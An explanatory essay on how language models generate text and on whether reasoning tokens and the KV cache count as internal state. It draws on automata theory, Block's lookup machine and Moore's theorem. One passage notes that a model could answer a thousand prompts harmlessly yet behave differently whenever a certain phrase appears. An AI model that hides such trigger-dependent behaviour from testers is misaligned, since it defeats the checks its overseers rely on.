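# What "trace" and "internal state" mean when a language model's output is read as evidence of its computation

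## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, with each new piece depending on the text before it. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all work this way. Many current models write out their working at length before they answer, and readers often treat that working as evidence of what happened inside the model.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that learned to solve problems by trial and error. An early version was asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. It squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and reached a fourth-degree equation. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to the original equation.

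Guo and colleagues were mainly interested in a change during training, when the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. Others take such words as signs of a change within a single solution. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026), for instance, treats "wait" and "hmm" as signals of a discontinuity in the reasoning, such as backtracking or a switch of strategy. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues reject this reading in *Position* (2026). They grant that a person who says "aha" may be indicating a sudden internal change, but argue that the model's step of computation after "aha" differs from the step before it only in having one more token in its input.

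The two sides could agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about this case, because their dispute is about what counts as "inside" the model and what makes a word a "sign" of something else.

### From tokens to scores

Before the network runs, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 entries. The context is all the tokens used to compute the next one, including those the model has already written. The user's question comes first in this sequence, and the network processes it in the same way as the other tokens.

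The network's weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model. Training sets their values, which then stay fixed while the model produces text.

A forward pass is one run of the network, from the context to a probability for every possible next token. The network first looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, or list of numbers. In one version of Meta's Llama 3, the list has 4,096 numbers. These vectors, one for each position in the text, then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions, and the second, a small feedforward network, works on each position separately. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector at each position, so the vector is a running sum of the embedding plus every update so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream, a way of describing the network that goes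 back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

In attention, a layer computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the layer compares its query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. A good match gives a high attention score. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to form a weighted average of the values. In "The dog chased", the layer might give "dog" a large weight when it updates the position of "chased", which would move information about who is chasing to that position. A position can take in information from earlier positions but never from later ones.

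A network's activations are all the numbers it computes during a forward pass, including the residual stream, queries, keys and values. They change with the context, unlike the weights, which stay the same. The weights and the context together fully determine the activations, because the forward pass itself involves no randomness.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more weight matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary.

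### One step with three tokens

Krishnamurthy works through a single step with a toy vocabulary of "cat", "ball" and "car". The context is "The dog chased" (the toy vocabulary has no articles), and the network's scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. A function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and divides by the total:

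p(token) = e^(score / T) ÷ (sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator picks. At T = 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11, and their sum is about 11.21. The probability of "cat" is therefore 7.39 / 11.21, or 0.66.

| Token | Score | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 0.5 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
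| ball | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| car | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading token, and a high one spreads it out. (Krishnamurthy prints slightly different figures for the last two columns; these are what the formula gives.)

The program that runs the model then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "ball", which happens about one time in four at T = 1, it appends "ball" to the context, runs the network again on the longer context, and draws another token. It repeats these steps until it draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit.

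Sampling discards much of the information in the probability distribution. The text now contains "ball" but no record that "cat" was the most probable token, and it would look the same if the network had given "ball" a probability of 0.98. The two distributions differ in entropy, the sum of −p log p over all tokens, which is high when the probability is spread out and low when one token dominates. The entropy of the T = 1 column is 1.22 bits, and the maximum for three tokens is 1.58. Probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 would give 0.16 bits.

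This missing information can matter in practice. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked entropy in over a million pieces of reasoning by fairly small models. The models spontaneously changed approach in only about 6.3% of them, and these changes seldom improved accuracy. But prompting the models to reconsider when entropy was high raised accuracy by 8.41 percentage points on a standard set of mathematics problems.

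Sampling also means that two runs from the same context can produce different text after the same forward pass. One may continue with "cat" and the other with "ball", and the difference comes only from the random draw. If "aha" had a probability of 0.3 at some point in a solution, about seven in ten runs from that point would continue with something else, after an identical computation.

### The KV cache

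The loop described so far is wasteful because the network would process the entire context again for each new token, even though only one token has been added since the previous step.

In attention, a position takes in nothing from later positions, so adding a token at the end cannot change any earlier activation. The keys and values at the old positions would be the same on every pass, so the program stores them for every layer and position instead of recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache (K for keys, V for values). When a new token arrives, the network computes a query, a key and a value for that position alone, adds the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with all the stored keys. The cache leaves out old queries because they are not needed again.

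For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 500, a network without a cache processes 1,000 positions to get the first new token, 1,001 to get the second, and about 625,000 by the end. With a cache, it processes the 1,000 positions of the prompt once and then one position for each further token, 1,499 in all. The network still has to compare each new query with every stored key, so the attention computation for each token grows in proportion to the length of the text before it. The cache also takes up several gigabytes of memory for a large model and a long text.

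The program could discard the cache and rebuild it from the tokens. This would take extra time, but the probabilities for the next token would be the same apart from small rounding differences.

The remark that the pass after "aha" differs from the one before it by a single token is correct about the context but leaves out the cache. The new pass also draws on keys and values that the network computed at every earlier position, and these carry results of intermediate computation that may never have appeared in the text. Each layer computes its keys and values from the vector that enters it, so the last layer's output and the final scores never go into the cache. The 0.66 for "cat" is gone, but much of the computation that led to it remains available. Krishnamurthy calls the cache an internal state, plainly using the phrase differently from Kambhampati and colleagues, who write that models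 have no internal state of the kind a person's "aha" would indicate.

### Reasoning tokens

Reasoning tokens, also called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, are the working that a model writes before its final answer. The model generates them in the same loop as any other token, and they differ mostly in their position. DeepSeek's training template, for example, puts the reasoning between one pair of markers and the answer between another. Once written, reasoning tokens are part of the context, so the probabilities for the answer depend on them just as they depend on the question.

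Users do not always see these tokens. DeepSeek-R1 displays them in full, whereas OpenAI's o1 hid them and sometimes showed a cleaned-up summary instead. Kambhampati and colleagues rightly distinguish the tokens from the summary, since the summary is a separately produced text.

Training controlled very little of R1-Zero's wording. The training program sampled 16 responses to each question. For mathematics, according to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a response earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. A further reward covered the correct use of the markers. To compare each response with its group, the program subtracted the group's average reward from the response's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation.

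If 4 of the 16 responses are right and all 16 use the markers properly, the average reward for accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable, and it applies the same number to every token in a response. A right response gets +1.73 whether or not it contains "aha". If a solution contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more probable too.

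This constrains the wording only loosely. Training would select against reasoning that tended to spoil the answer. The model also starts with patterns learned from ordinary text, including a large amount of worked mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The training formula penalizes it for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. People write "wait" when they catch a mistake, so it is not very surprising that the word appears at the same point in the model's output. Where the learned patterns did not favor one choice, the wording varied, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution.

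For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, human annotators rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. Another model imitated their rewrites, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the results. DeepSeek wanted reasoning in the first person because users find it more engaging. In the paper's supplement, it warns that the "vivid reasoning patterns" mainly reflect its own engineering and may win more trust than they deserve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning easier to read but the model slightly worse at its tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues write that training "typically" puts no direct pressure on intermediate tokens. That describes R1-Zero reasonably well, but not R1, whose use of "I" and "hmm" partly reflects DeepSeek's style choices.

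### Probes and interventions

Researchers with access to a model's weights can record its activations and work on them directly, so they don't have to rely on its text. They often use two tools.

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one, a researcher might record the residual stream each time a model reaches an intermediate result, label each recording according to whether the result was correct, and fit a simple formula that predicts the label. If the formula also succeeds on new recordings, the activations contain information about correctness. Zhang and colleagues did this with reasoning models in 2025 and got accurate predictions. But as the Hugging Face article *J-Space* (2026) points out, a probe's success doesn't show whether the information it finds affects the output.

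To do that, researchers change some activations during a forward pass and observe how the output changes. The same article describes an experiment by Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, without naming the animal. When the researchers replaced the component of the activations associated with "spider" with the one associated with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In a larger series of such replacements, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength.

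Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) studied a case similar to the "aha" one in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They separated the activations at one layer of a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1 into 32,768 components. They estimated how much each component raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the word appeared, and kept the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Adding these components back in while the model wrote changed the reasoning as well as the word count. Depending on the component, the text went back to the start of the problem, contained many expressions of uncertainty, or finished with an answer.

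Some activations must raise the probability of "wait", just as some must for "the", so finding them is not a discovery in itself. Their effect on the later reasoning is more interesting. But Troitskii and colleagues kept adding the component at every new token, not just the one before "wait", so their experiment is good evidence that these components influence the reasoning and much weaker evidence that anything sudden happens at the word itself.

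## The model as a function from input to output

An input-output description states which outputs follow which inputs, but not how the system produces them. For a language model, a complete description gives the probability of every possible next token after each context the model can take, such as "The dog chased". It does not mention layers, attention or the KV cache. Someone who uses a model through a website cannot record its activations and has only the prompts and the text the model returned.

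A forward pass involves no randomness, so the model assigns exactly one output to each context. This makes it a function in the mathematical sense. In *Executable Language*, Berzanskis compares the core of a language model to sin(x), which also gives the same result for the same input, and writes that the two differ only in scale. We can learn about the inside of the model from this comparison only to the extent that a model's input-output behavior determines its mechanism.

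### Marr's levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study a system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to models like ChatGPT. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level covers the procedure that approximates this solution, and the implementation level covers the physical device that carries out the procedure. A child who adds two numbers from right to left, carrying where necessary, may follow the same algorithm as a cash register, but the child implements it with a pencil and the register with wires.

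A language model's implementation includes the chips and numerical details, such as whether the program stores each activation in 16 or 32 bits. The KV cache is harder to classify as algorithm or implementation, because it saves computation without changing the probabilities. One could say that networks with and without the cache run different algorithms, or that they run the same algorithm with different amounts of computation, depending on how finely one describes the steps.

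*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) equates Marr's computational level with the input-output mapping. This is close, but Marr's level also includes what the system is supposed to compute, and real systems fall short of that. Ku and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, an older model, counting the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in ordinary text. Saying that GPT-4 counts letters describes the task, but a description of its input-output mapping has to include its mistakes.

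### Three ways to add the first n integers

Suppose three programs each take a whole number n from 1 to 1,000 and return the sum 1 + 2 + … + n. The first loops from 1 to n, adding each number to a running total. The second computes n(n + 1)/2. The third looks up n in a table of 1,000 precomputed answers.

| | Loop | Formula | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for n = 100 | 5,050 | 5,050 | 5,050 |
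| Intermediate results | 1, 3, 6, …, 4,950 | 101, then 10,100 | none |
| Work for n = 100 | 100 additions | one addition, one multiplication, one halving | one retrieval |
| Stored answers | none | none | 1,000 |
| Output for n = 1,001 | 501,501 | 501,501 | no entry |

For n from 1 to 1,000, the programs have the same input-output description, so their answers alone can't distinguish them. Timing them would help, because the loop takes about ten times as long for n = 1,000 as for n = 100 and the formula does not. But this treats the time taken as another output, much as psychologists do when they use reaction times to study how people think.

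Access to the inside would show whether the program uses the loop, the formula or the table, because a change inside affects each one differently. If someone adds 1 to the loop's running total halfway through, the answer for n = 100 becomes 5,051. Adding 1 to the formula's 10,100 gives 5,050.5. Changing row 50 of the table has no effect on the answer for 100. The experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude was an intervention of this kind.

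The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called agreement in function weak equivalence and agreement in process strong equivalence. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) applies the distinction to Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Centaur's choices match people's, but only at the computational level, which leaves open whether the model reaches them the way people do.

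### The argument from behaviour

The example suggests a general argument:

1. An input-output description fixes only which output follows each input.
2. Procedures with different steps can produce the same output for every input.
3. Evidence that consists only of inputs and outputs is then the same, whichever of these procedures produced it.
4. So this evidence cannot, on its own, settle which procedure a system uses.

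The second premise is obvious for sums but less obvious for conversation, where one might suspect that only something like thinking could produce the right replies. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to remove this suspicion.

Block imagines a machine that converses with a judge by typing for an hour. People can type only finitely many strings of letters in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. A team of programmers lists all the conversations in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge replies with C, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B, C. Block thinks the machine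 has "the intelligence of a toaster", even though it has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type.

Like a language model, the machine takes the whole conversation so far and returns a continuation, with some randomness in the choice. A larger table could list the probability that a given model assigns to every next token after every context, and its input-output description would then match the model's exactly.

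Block defended psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, reveals its lack of intelligence. The argument about mechanism does not depend on resolving this dispute. It requires only that a search through a table and a person's thinking could lead to the same replies.

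### Moore's theorem

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the output for every input, but no tester ever does. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore proved that this incomplete knowledge creates a further problem. His theorem concerns sequential machines, which have a finite number of states. Each input moves the machine to a next state that depends only on its present state and the input, and its output depends on its state. The experimenter knows all this, but doesn't know how many states the machine has or what rules determine the next state, and cannot open the machine. They may feed any finite sequences of inputs to any finite number of copies that start in the same state.

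*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) restates Moore's result that, for any machine and any finite experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart. No finite experiment can therefore identify a completely unknown machine.

A lamp with one button shows why. The lamp starts off, and an experimenter presses the button ten times. The lamp alternates between on and off, ending off. At least two machines would behave this way. The simplest has two states, "off" and "on", and each press switches it to the other state. Another has eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, and its lamp is on in the odd-numbered states. It starts in state 0, and each press moves it up by one until it reaches state 10, where it stays. The two machines first differ on the eleventh press, when the two-state lamp comes on and the eleven-state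 lamp stays off.

The experimenter can of course press an eleventh time. But then a machine with twelve states, stuck at state 11 from there on, fits everything observed so far. For every number of presses there is a longer machine that misbehaves just afterwards. As Fields puts it, observation can set a lower limit on the number of states but never an upper one. (Moore also proved that an experiment on a machine whose design is known may fail to reveal the state it started in, which is a separate problem.)

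Someone testing a language model has to work out both what it will do, which is where the rival lamps differ, and how it will do it, which is the only difference between the three programs for sums. A model could give a thousand harmless answers and still behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Even if the tester could try every prompt, they would not know the steps between prompt and answer.

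Moore's theorem depends on the words "completely unknown". If the manufacturer guarantees that the lamp has at most ten states, 18 presses are enough to predict it forever. The lamp and any rival explanation with at most ten states have at most 20 states in total. Before any press, these states fall into two groups, those with the lamp on and those with it off. If a further press doesn't separate any states that were still in the same group, no later press will. Starting from two groups, 20 states allow at most 18 such separations, so a rival that agrees with the lamp for 18 presses will always agree with it.

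The guarantee determines the lamp's behaviour but not its mechanism, because a machine that cycles through four states (off, on, off, on) behaves exactly like the one with two states.

### What background knowledge rules out

Engineers already know a language model's architecture, how many weights it has, roughly what text it was trained on, and how much memory and time it uses for each token. These facts rule out most of the other mechanisms that could produce the same outputs, including a lookup table.

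With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 20 tokens, or about 15 English words, is

100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10²⁰ rows of the table. Each row has 100,000 probabilities, which take up 200,000 bytes at two bytes each. A model with 100 billion weights, also at two bytes each, takes up 2 × 10¹¹ bytes, which is enough space for a million rows.

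Even without the gibberish prompts, which are most of them, the table would be far larger than the model. When Block considered the objection from size, he started from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposed, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A table with 10¹⁵ rows would be a billion times larger than the model, and it would cover only single sentences. Block put an hour's conversation at about 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that, in general, the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. In the example here, each extra token multiplies the number of rows by 100,000, while the model's weights stay the same size and its cache grows by one position.

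Block replied that his argument requires only a logically possible machine. This is a good answer to people who define intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, because one conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. It does little to explain how a particular model works on a particular computer.

Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, takes the objection further with an imaginary "Summation Room", where a person who cannot add receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must use a book to return their sums. Book A is a lookup table that would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Book B is a pamphlet with the sums of all pairs of single digits and four short procedures for working through the columns from right to left. Levesque argues that since Book A cannot exist, any real book must have the reader take the numbers apart, do smaller sums and combine the results, and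 that a reader who does this is adding. Levesque thinks a book for unrestricted conversation would be even harder to fake.

I think this is right about the table, but it leaves largely open what replaces it. Levesque also describes a Book D, which handles the columns two at a time with a table of 100 × 100 entries, and a Book C, which breaks the task into sums of two ten-digit numbers and looks those up. Both give the same answers as Book B through different intermediate results. The limit on size therefore implies that there must be structured steps, but not which ones.

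The limit on size is also a fact about the machine that nobody could infer from its answers. Block made this point against a proposal, based on a remark by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, to define intelligence as giving sensible replies without an exponential explosion of search. He answered that this definition already includes a condition on the internal processing. The argument from behaviour also includes such a condition. Its conclusion still holds when outputs are the only evidence, but researchers usually have other evidence.

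Small networks trained on modular addition are a real case of the three programs for sums. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network first memorised answers, then learned a general method, and finally dropped what it had memorised. Memorised answers don't cover new sums. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12. Correct answers to inputs outside the training data are therefore good evidence against pure memorisation.

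Correct answers do not show which general method a network used. Some networks trained on modular addition use the Clock algorithm, which represents each number as an angle, adds the two angles and reads off the result. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that similar networks tend to use a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which works with the average of two points on the circle. Which one a network learns depends on details such as its width and the strength of its attention. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), both can coexist in one network. The researchers knew the task, the training data and the general type of network, but they still had to examine the network's internals to find out which algorithm it used.

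### "Just a function"

Berzanskis's comparison with sine is correct for a single forward pass. But sine is a function, and there are several ways to compute it. A calculator could look up sin(0.5) in a table. It could also use the polynomial x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, which gives 0.5 − 0.02083 + 0.00026 = 0.47943, correct to five decimal places. Only the polynomial produces intermediate results, so knowing which function the calculator computes isn't enough to know how it computes it.

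Evaluating a function can consist of making inferences. A program that solves sudoku puzzles by elimination always returns the same grid for the same puzzle, and it gets there by ruling out one number after another. Berzanskis writes that the model does no interpreting and does not infer what the user "really meant", because the function "just evaluates", but that does not follow. Whether a forward pass contains steps comparable to the sudoku program's is a question about the algorithm, and the experiment with the spider and the ant is some evidence that it does, at least for some prompts. Berzanskis also writes that the model is not retrieving its output from a database. That is very plausible, but it is also a claim about mechanism, and the size of the table supports it far better than the comparison with sine does.

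*A non-anthropomorphized view of LLMs* (2025), a post on the blog ADD / XOR / ROL, describes a language model as a "big recurrence equation" and argues that concepts such as ethics or the will to survive do not apply to functions. It compares wondering whether a model will wake up to wondering whether a numerical weather forecast will. But a weather forecast is a function with a lot of internal structure. The program predicts tomorrow's rain from today's measurements by computing pressures and winds at many places and times, and meteorologists can inspect these values. This structure does not give the forecast a will to survive, and the post may well be right about language models too. Its conclusion still needs support from facts about what the models compute, because programs with very different internal computations can all be described as functions.

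Berzanskis adds that the function has no memory and that "the state lives in the input". This is accurate for one forward pass. But a model makes hundreds of passes to write a paragraph, and the cache carries results from each pass to the next.

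## What "internal state" means

Berzanskis locates a language model's state in its input, while Krishnamurthy locates it in the KV cache. Both are describing the same loop. The definition of "state" in automata theory, the mathematics of machines that read symbols one at a time, helps clarify what each has right.

### Histories that make no further difference

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, work through the example of a parity machine, which reads a string of 0s and 1s and tracks whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The machine starts in the state "even". A 0 leaves the state alone and a 1 switches it, so the string 10110 takes the machine through odd, odd, even, odd and odd. The string 1 also leaves it in "odd". After either string, the same further symbols will take the machine through the same states. For example, if the next symbol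 is 1, the count becomes even in both cases.

The general definition is that two histories put a system in the same state if every possible continuation produces the same behaviour after both. This is called Nerode equivalence, after the mathematician Anil Nerode. For a machine that accepts some strings and rejects others, histories x and y are equivalent when

for every continuation w, the machine accepts xw if and only if it accepts yw

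Equivalent histories form a class. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a finite-state machine can do a given job exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state for each class. Parity has two classes. A machine that checks whether a string has as many 0s as 1s would need infinitely many states, because 0, 00, 000 and so on each need a different number of 1s to balance them.

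The definition depends only on behaviour. The lamp that cycles through four states (off, on, off, on) has two classes, since nobody could distinguish the first "off" from the second by pressing the button. Someone who opened the lamp would still find four states, and both counts are correct because the first describes the lamp's behaviour and the second its mechanism.

### Candidates in a language model

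A language model gives probabilities instead of accepting or rejecting strings, so the definition needs a small change. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) treats a language model as a function from strings to probabilities for the next symbol. Two strings are equivalent if these probabilities match after every continuation. *Computational Mechanics* groups histories that give the same probabilities for the whole future and calls these groups causal states. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* explains that causal states are minimal sufficient statistics, so they keep everything about the past that helps predict the future and nothing else.

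Two contexts that give the same probabilities for the next token may still lead to different probabilities later on, as *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) points out, so matching next-token probabilities are not enough to show that the contexts share a state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a board game that illustrates this. Players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows, and the first column holds 10 disks on one board and 990 on another. All seven moves are legal on both boards, but after ten more disks in the first column, an eleventh is legal on only the first board. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

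For a language model, there are at least three things one might call the state after a given context:

- The token state is the sequence of tokens so far.
- The activation state is the set of numbers the network computes from those tokens, including the KV cache.
- The predictive class is the set of all contexts that have the same future as this one.

The same tokens always give the same activations, and the same activations always give the same probabilities for future tokens. Different activations can also give the same probabilities. For example, if every number in the network's last weight matrix were zero, the model would give all tokens the same probability after any context. All contexts would then belong to a single predictive class, even though their caches would still differ.

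The candidates also differ in size. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits to store, so 1,000 tokens take about 2 kilobytes. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports that a conventional model with 834 million weights stores 144 KiB of keys and values per token. For 1,000 tokens, that is about 147 megabytes, roughly 70,000 times the size of the tokens the model computes them from.

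The size of the predictive classes depends on which continuations are allowed. If the only question is whether the number of 1s is even, 10110 and 1 belong to the same class, but a request to repeat the string separates them. Users can ask a chat model about almost any detail of a conversation, so a capable one probably puts nearly every context in its own class. Limiting the question produces larger classes. Park and Choi do this by defining equivalence relative to a model's weights, a range of contexts and a particular computation.

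With real models, one would also want to treat probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 as the same, but this causes a problem. If a difference of 0.05 is close enough, then 0.50 matches 0.54 and 0.54 matches 0.58, but 0.50 doesn't match 0.58. Contexts that are only approximately equivalent therefore don't sort into separate classes. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* also considers exact ways of grouping probabilities, which avoid this problem. One could, for example, round them to fixed steps.

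The classes also need not match the states of what the text describes. Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan. Two routes that end at the same intersection leave a driver with the same options, so a model that had learned the map should treat them alike. The models' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers tested longer continuations, the models often treated such routes differently, and the street map reconstructed from their output contained streets with impossible orientations. The models also became much worse at planning routes when the researchers added detours. Each model was in some state after every route, but that state did not reliably correspond to a place in Manhattan.

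### Why the weights are not a state

The weights are not part of the state, even though they strongly influence what a model does next, because they are the same after every context. If they were the state, "The dog chased" and a question about algebra would put the model in the same state, and it would have to continue both in the same way. The weights correspond to the parity machine's rule that a 0 keeps the state and a 1 switches it. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction when it describes the KV cache as vectors derived from the context and separate from the learned weights.

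This holds while a model is generating text. During training, the weights are part of the state of the training process, because they change with each batch of examples and what the training program does next depends on their current values.

### Whether only the tokens persist

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe generation as a loop. S(0) is the user's input, and M is the network together with the random draw. At each step,

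S(k+1) = S(k) followed by M(S(k))

If S(0) is "The dog chased" and M returns "ball", then S(1) is "The dog chased ball", and M runs again on S(1). (To make M strictly a function, Levy and colleagues suggest counting the random number generator's seed as part of its input.) They conclude that the tokens are "the only persistent artifact". On this view, whatever the network computes during one step is lost when the step ends, and the next step recomputes it from the tokens. They set aside the KV cache because the network could recompute everything in it.

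The idea is older than language models. Infostory's *Alan Turing On Computable Numbers* (2013) quotes a passage from Turing's 1936 paper about a person who calculates by hand and may at any point "go away and forget all about it", as long as they leave a note explaining how to continue. The note must allow them to carry out one step and write the next note.

Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…*, arrives at a conclusion that sounds like the opposite, namely that the KV cache is an exact internal state. The proof has two steps. Adding a token w at the end leaves all the stored keys and values unchanged. And at the new position, each layer needs only the vector from the layer below and the keys and values already stored for that layer. If X(n) is the cache after n tokens, then X(n) and w together determine the scores for the following token as well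 as the next cache:

X(n+1) = φ(X(n), w)

scores = η(X(n), w)

The parity machine works this way too, since its old state and a new symbol determine its new state and output. Pakniyat also calls the cache a minimal sufficient statistic, but the proof shows only that it is sufficient. The cache is not minimal in the model whose last weight matrix is all zeros, because it keeps growing even though there is nothing to keep track of.

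The two accounts are compatible. A program can rebuild the cache from the tokens, or it can delete the old tokens and keep the cache along with the newest token, and in either case the model continues as before. Levy and colleagues are right about information when they say that only tokens persist, but the cache also stays in the computer's memory from one step to the next.

The same confusion came up on an AI forum. One contributor argued that a model asked how it wrote a poem could not be describing its internal state while writing, because that state was "gone forever" and only the words were left. Someone replied that the tokens determine every internal state, so the model could in principle reproduce it at any later time, and that a person's earlier mental state is also gone but has left effects in memory. The first contributor withdrew the argument as "overly pedantic, and also false"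 for models that use a KV cache, but kept a reservation about contexts that have grown too long for the model.

Much of the disagreement comes down to whether a state counts as persisting if the network can recompute it exactly from the tokens.

| Claim | If it counts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tokens persist (Levy and colleagues) | false | true |
| The KV cache is an internal state that persists (Pakniyat) | true | false |
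| The state in which the model wrote the poem is gone | false | true |
| There is no internal state for "aha" to mark a change in (Kambhampati and colleagues) | false | true |

Under the stricter standard, no deterministic machine with a known starting state would have an internal state, because anyone who knows the input and the machine's rule can recompute it. For example, anyone who knows the string 10110 and the parity machine's rule can work out that the machine is in the state "odd". The term "internal state" would then lose the meaning it has in automata theory. The parity machine discards its input, whereas a language model's program usually keeps the text, but keeping a copy of the input elsewhere doesn't remove a machine's state.

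Part of the disagreement is about the word "stateless". Programmers call a service stateless if it keeps nothing between requests, so each request must contain everything the service needs. The network is stateless in this sense because it gives the same probabilities whenever it receives the same context, but the loop of network and growing context is not, because what it does next depends on what it has done so far. Levy and colleagues can therefore consistently call the individual steps stateless and the tokens the state of the whole process.

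### What the definition does not settle

A program could recompute every activation, but the network itself can access earlier activations only in certain ways, which limits the results that later steps can use. Suppose a network has 32 layers and a useful result first appears in the output of layer 20. At later positions, layers 21 to 32 can read the result through the cache, but layers 1 to 20 cannot. If the model writes the result as a token, all 32 layers can use it at the next position. In an ordinary model, the sampled token is the only way for the last layer's output to get back to the first layer.

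The token state deserves attention because writing tokens can help a model compute things that are hard to compute in a single pass. Park and Choi note that networks with a fixed number of layers have trouble with some tasks that finite machines can do. A standard example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. To give the parity of a long string in a single pass, a network has to combine all the symbols within its limited number of layers. If it can write "odd, odd, even, odd, odd" as it reads 10110, each step needs only the previous word and one new symbol. Levy and colleagues cite proofs that, for at least some constructions, writing tokens lets a model solve problems it otherwise could not.

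The tokens are a complete state only as long as nobody alters the activations. The experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" changed the answer without changing the prompt. If a researcher makes such a change to the cache, its effects can last for many steps, but they disappear if the program rebuilds the cache from the text.

### Back to "aha"

Kambhampati and colleagues deny that models have the kind of internal state that a person's "aha" would indicate. If they mean that models have no internal state at all, their claim depends on the strict standard. If they mean that models have nothing like a human realization, the claim may be true, but supporting it requires evidence about what the activations contain.

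They also point out that the next forward pass has only one more token in its context, but this is true of every token in every text, so it cannot show that nothing important changed. A small change in the input can change the state a lot or not at all, depending on the machine. For example, the strings 10110 and 101101 differ by one symbol, but they leave the parity machine in opposite states.

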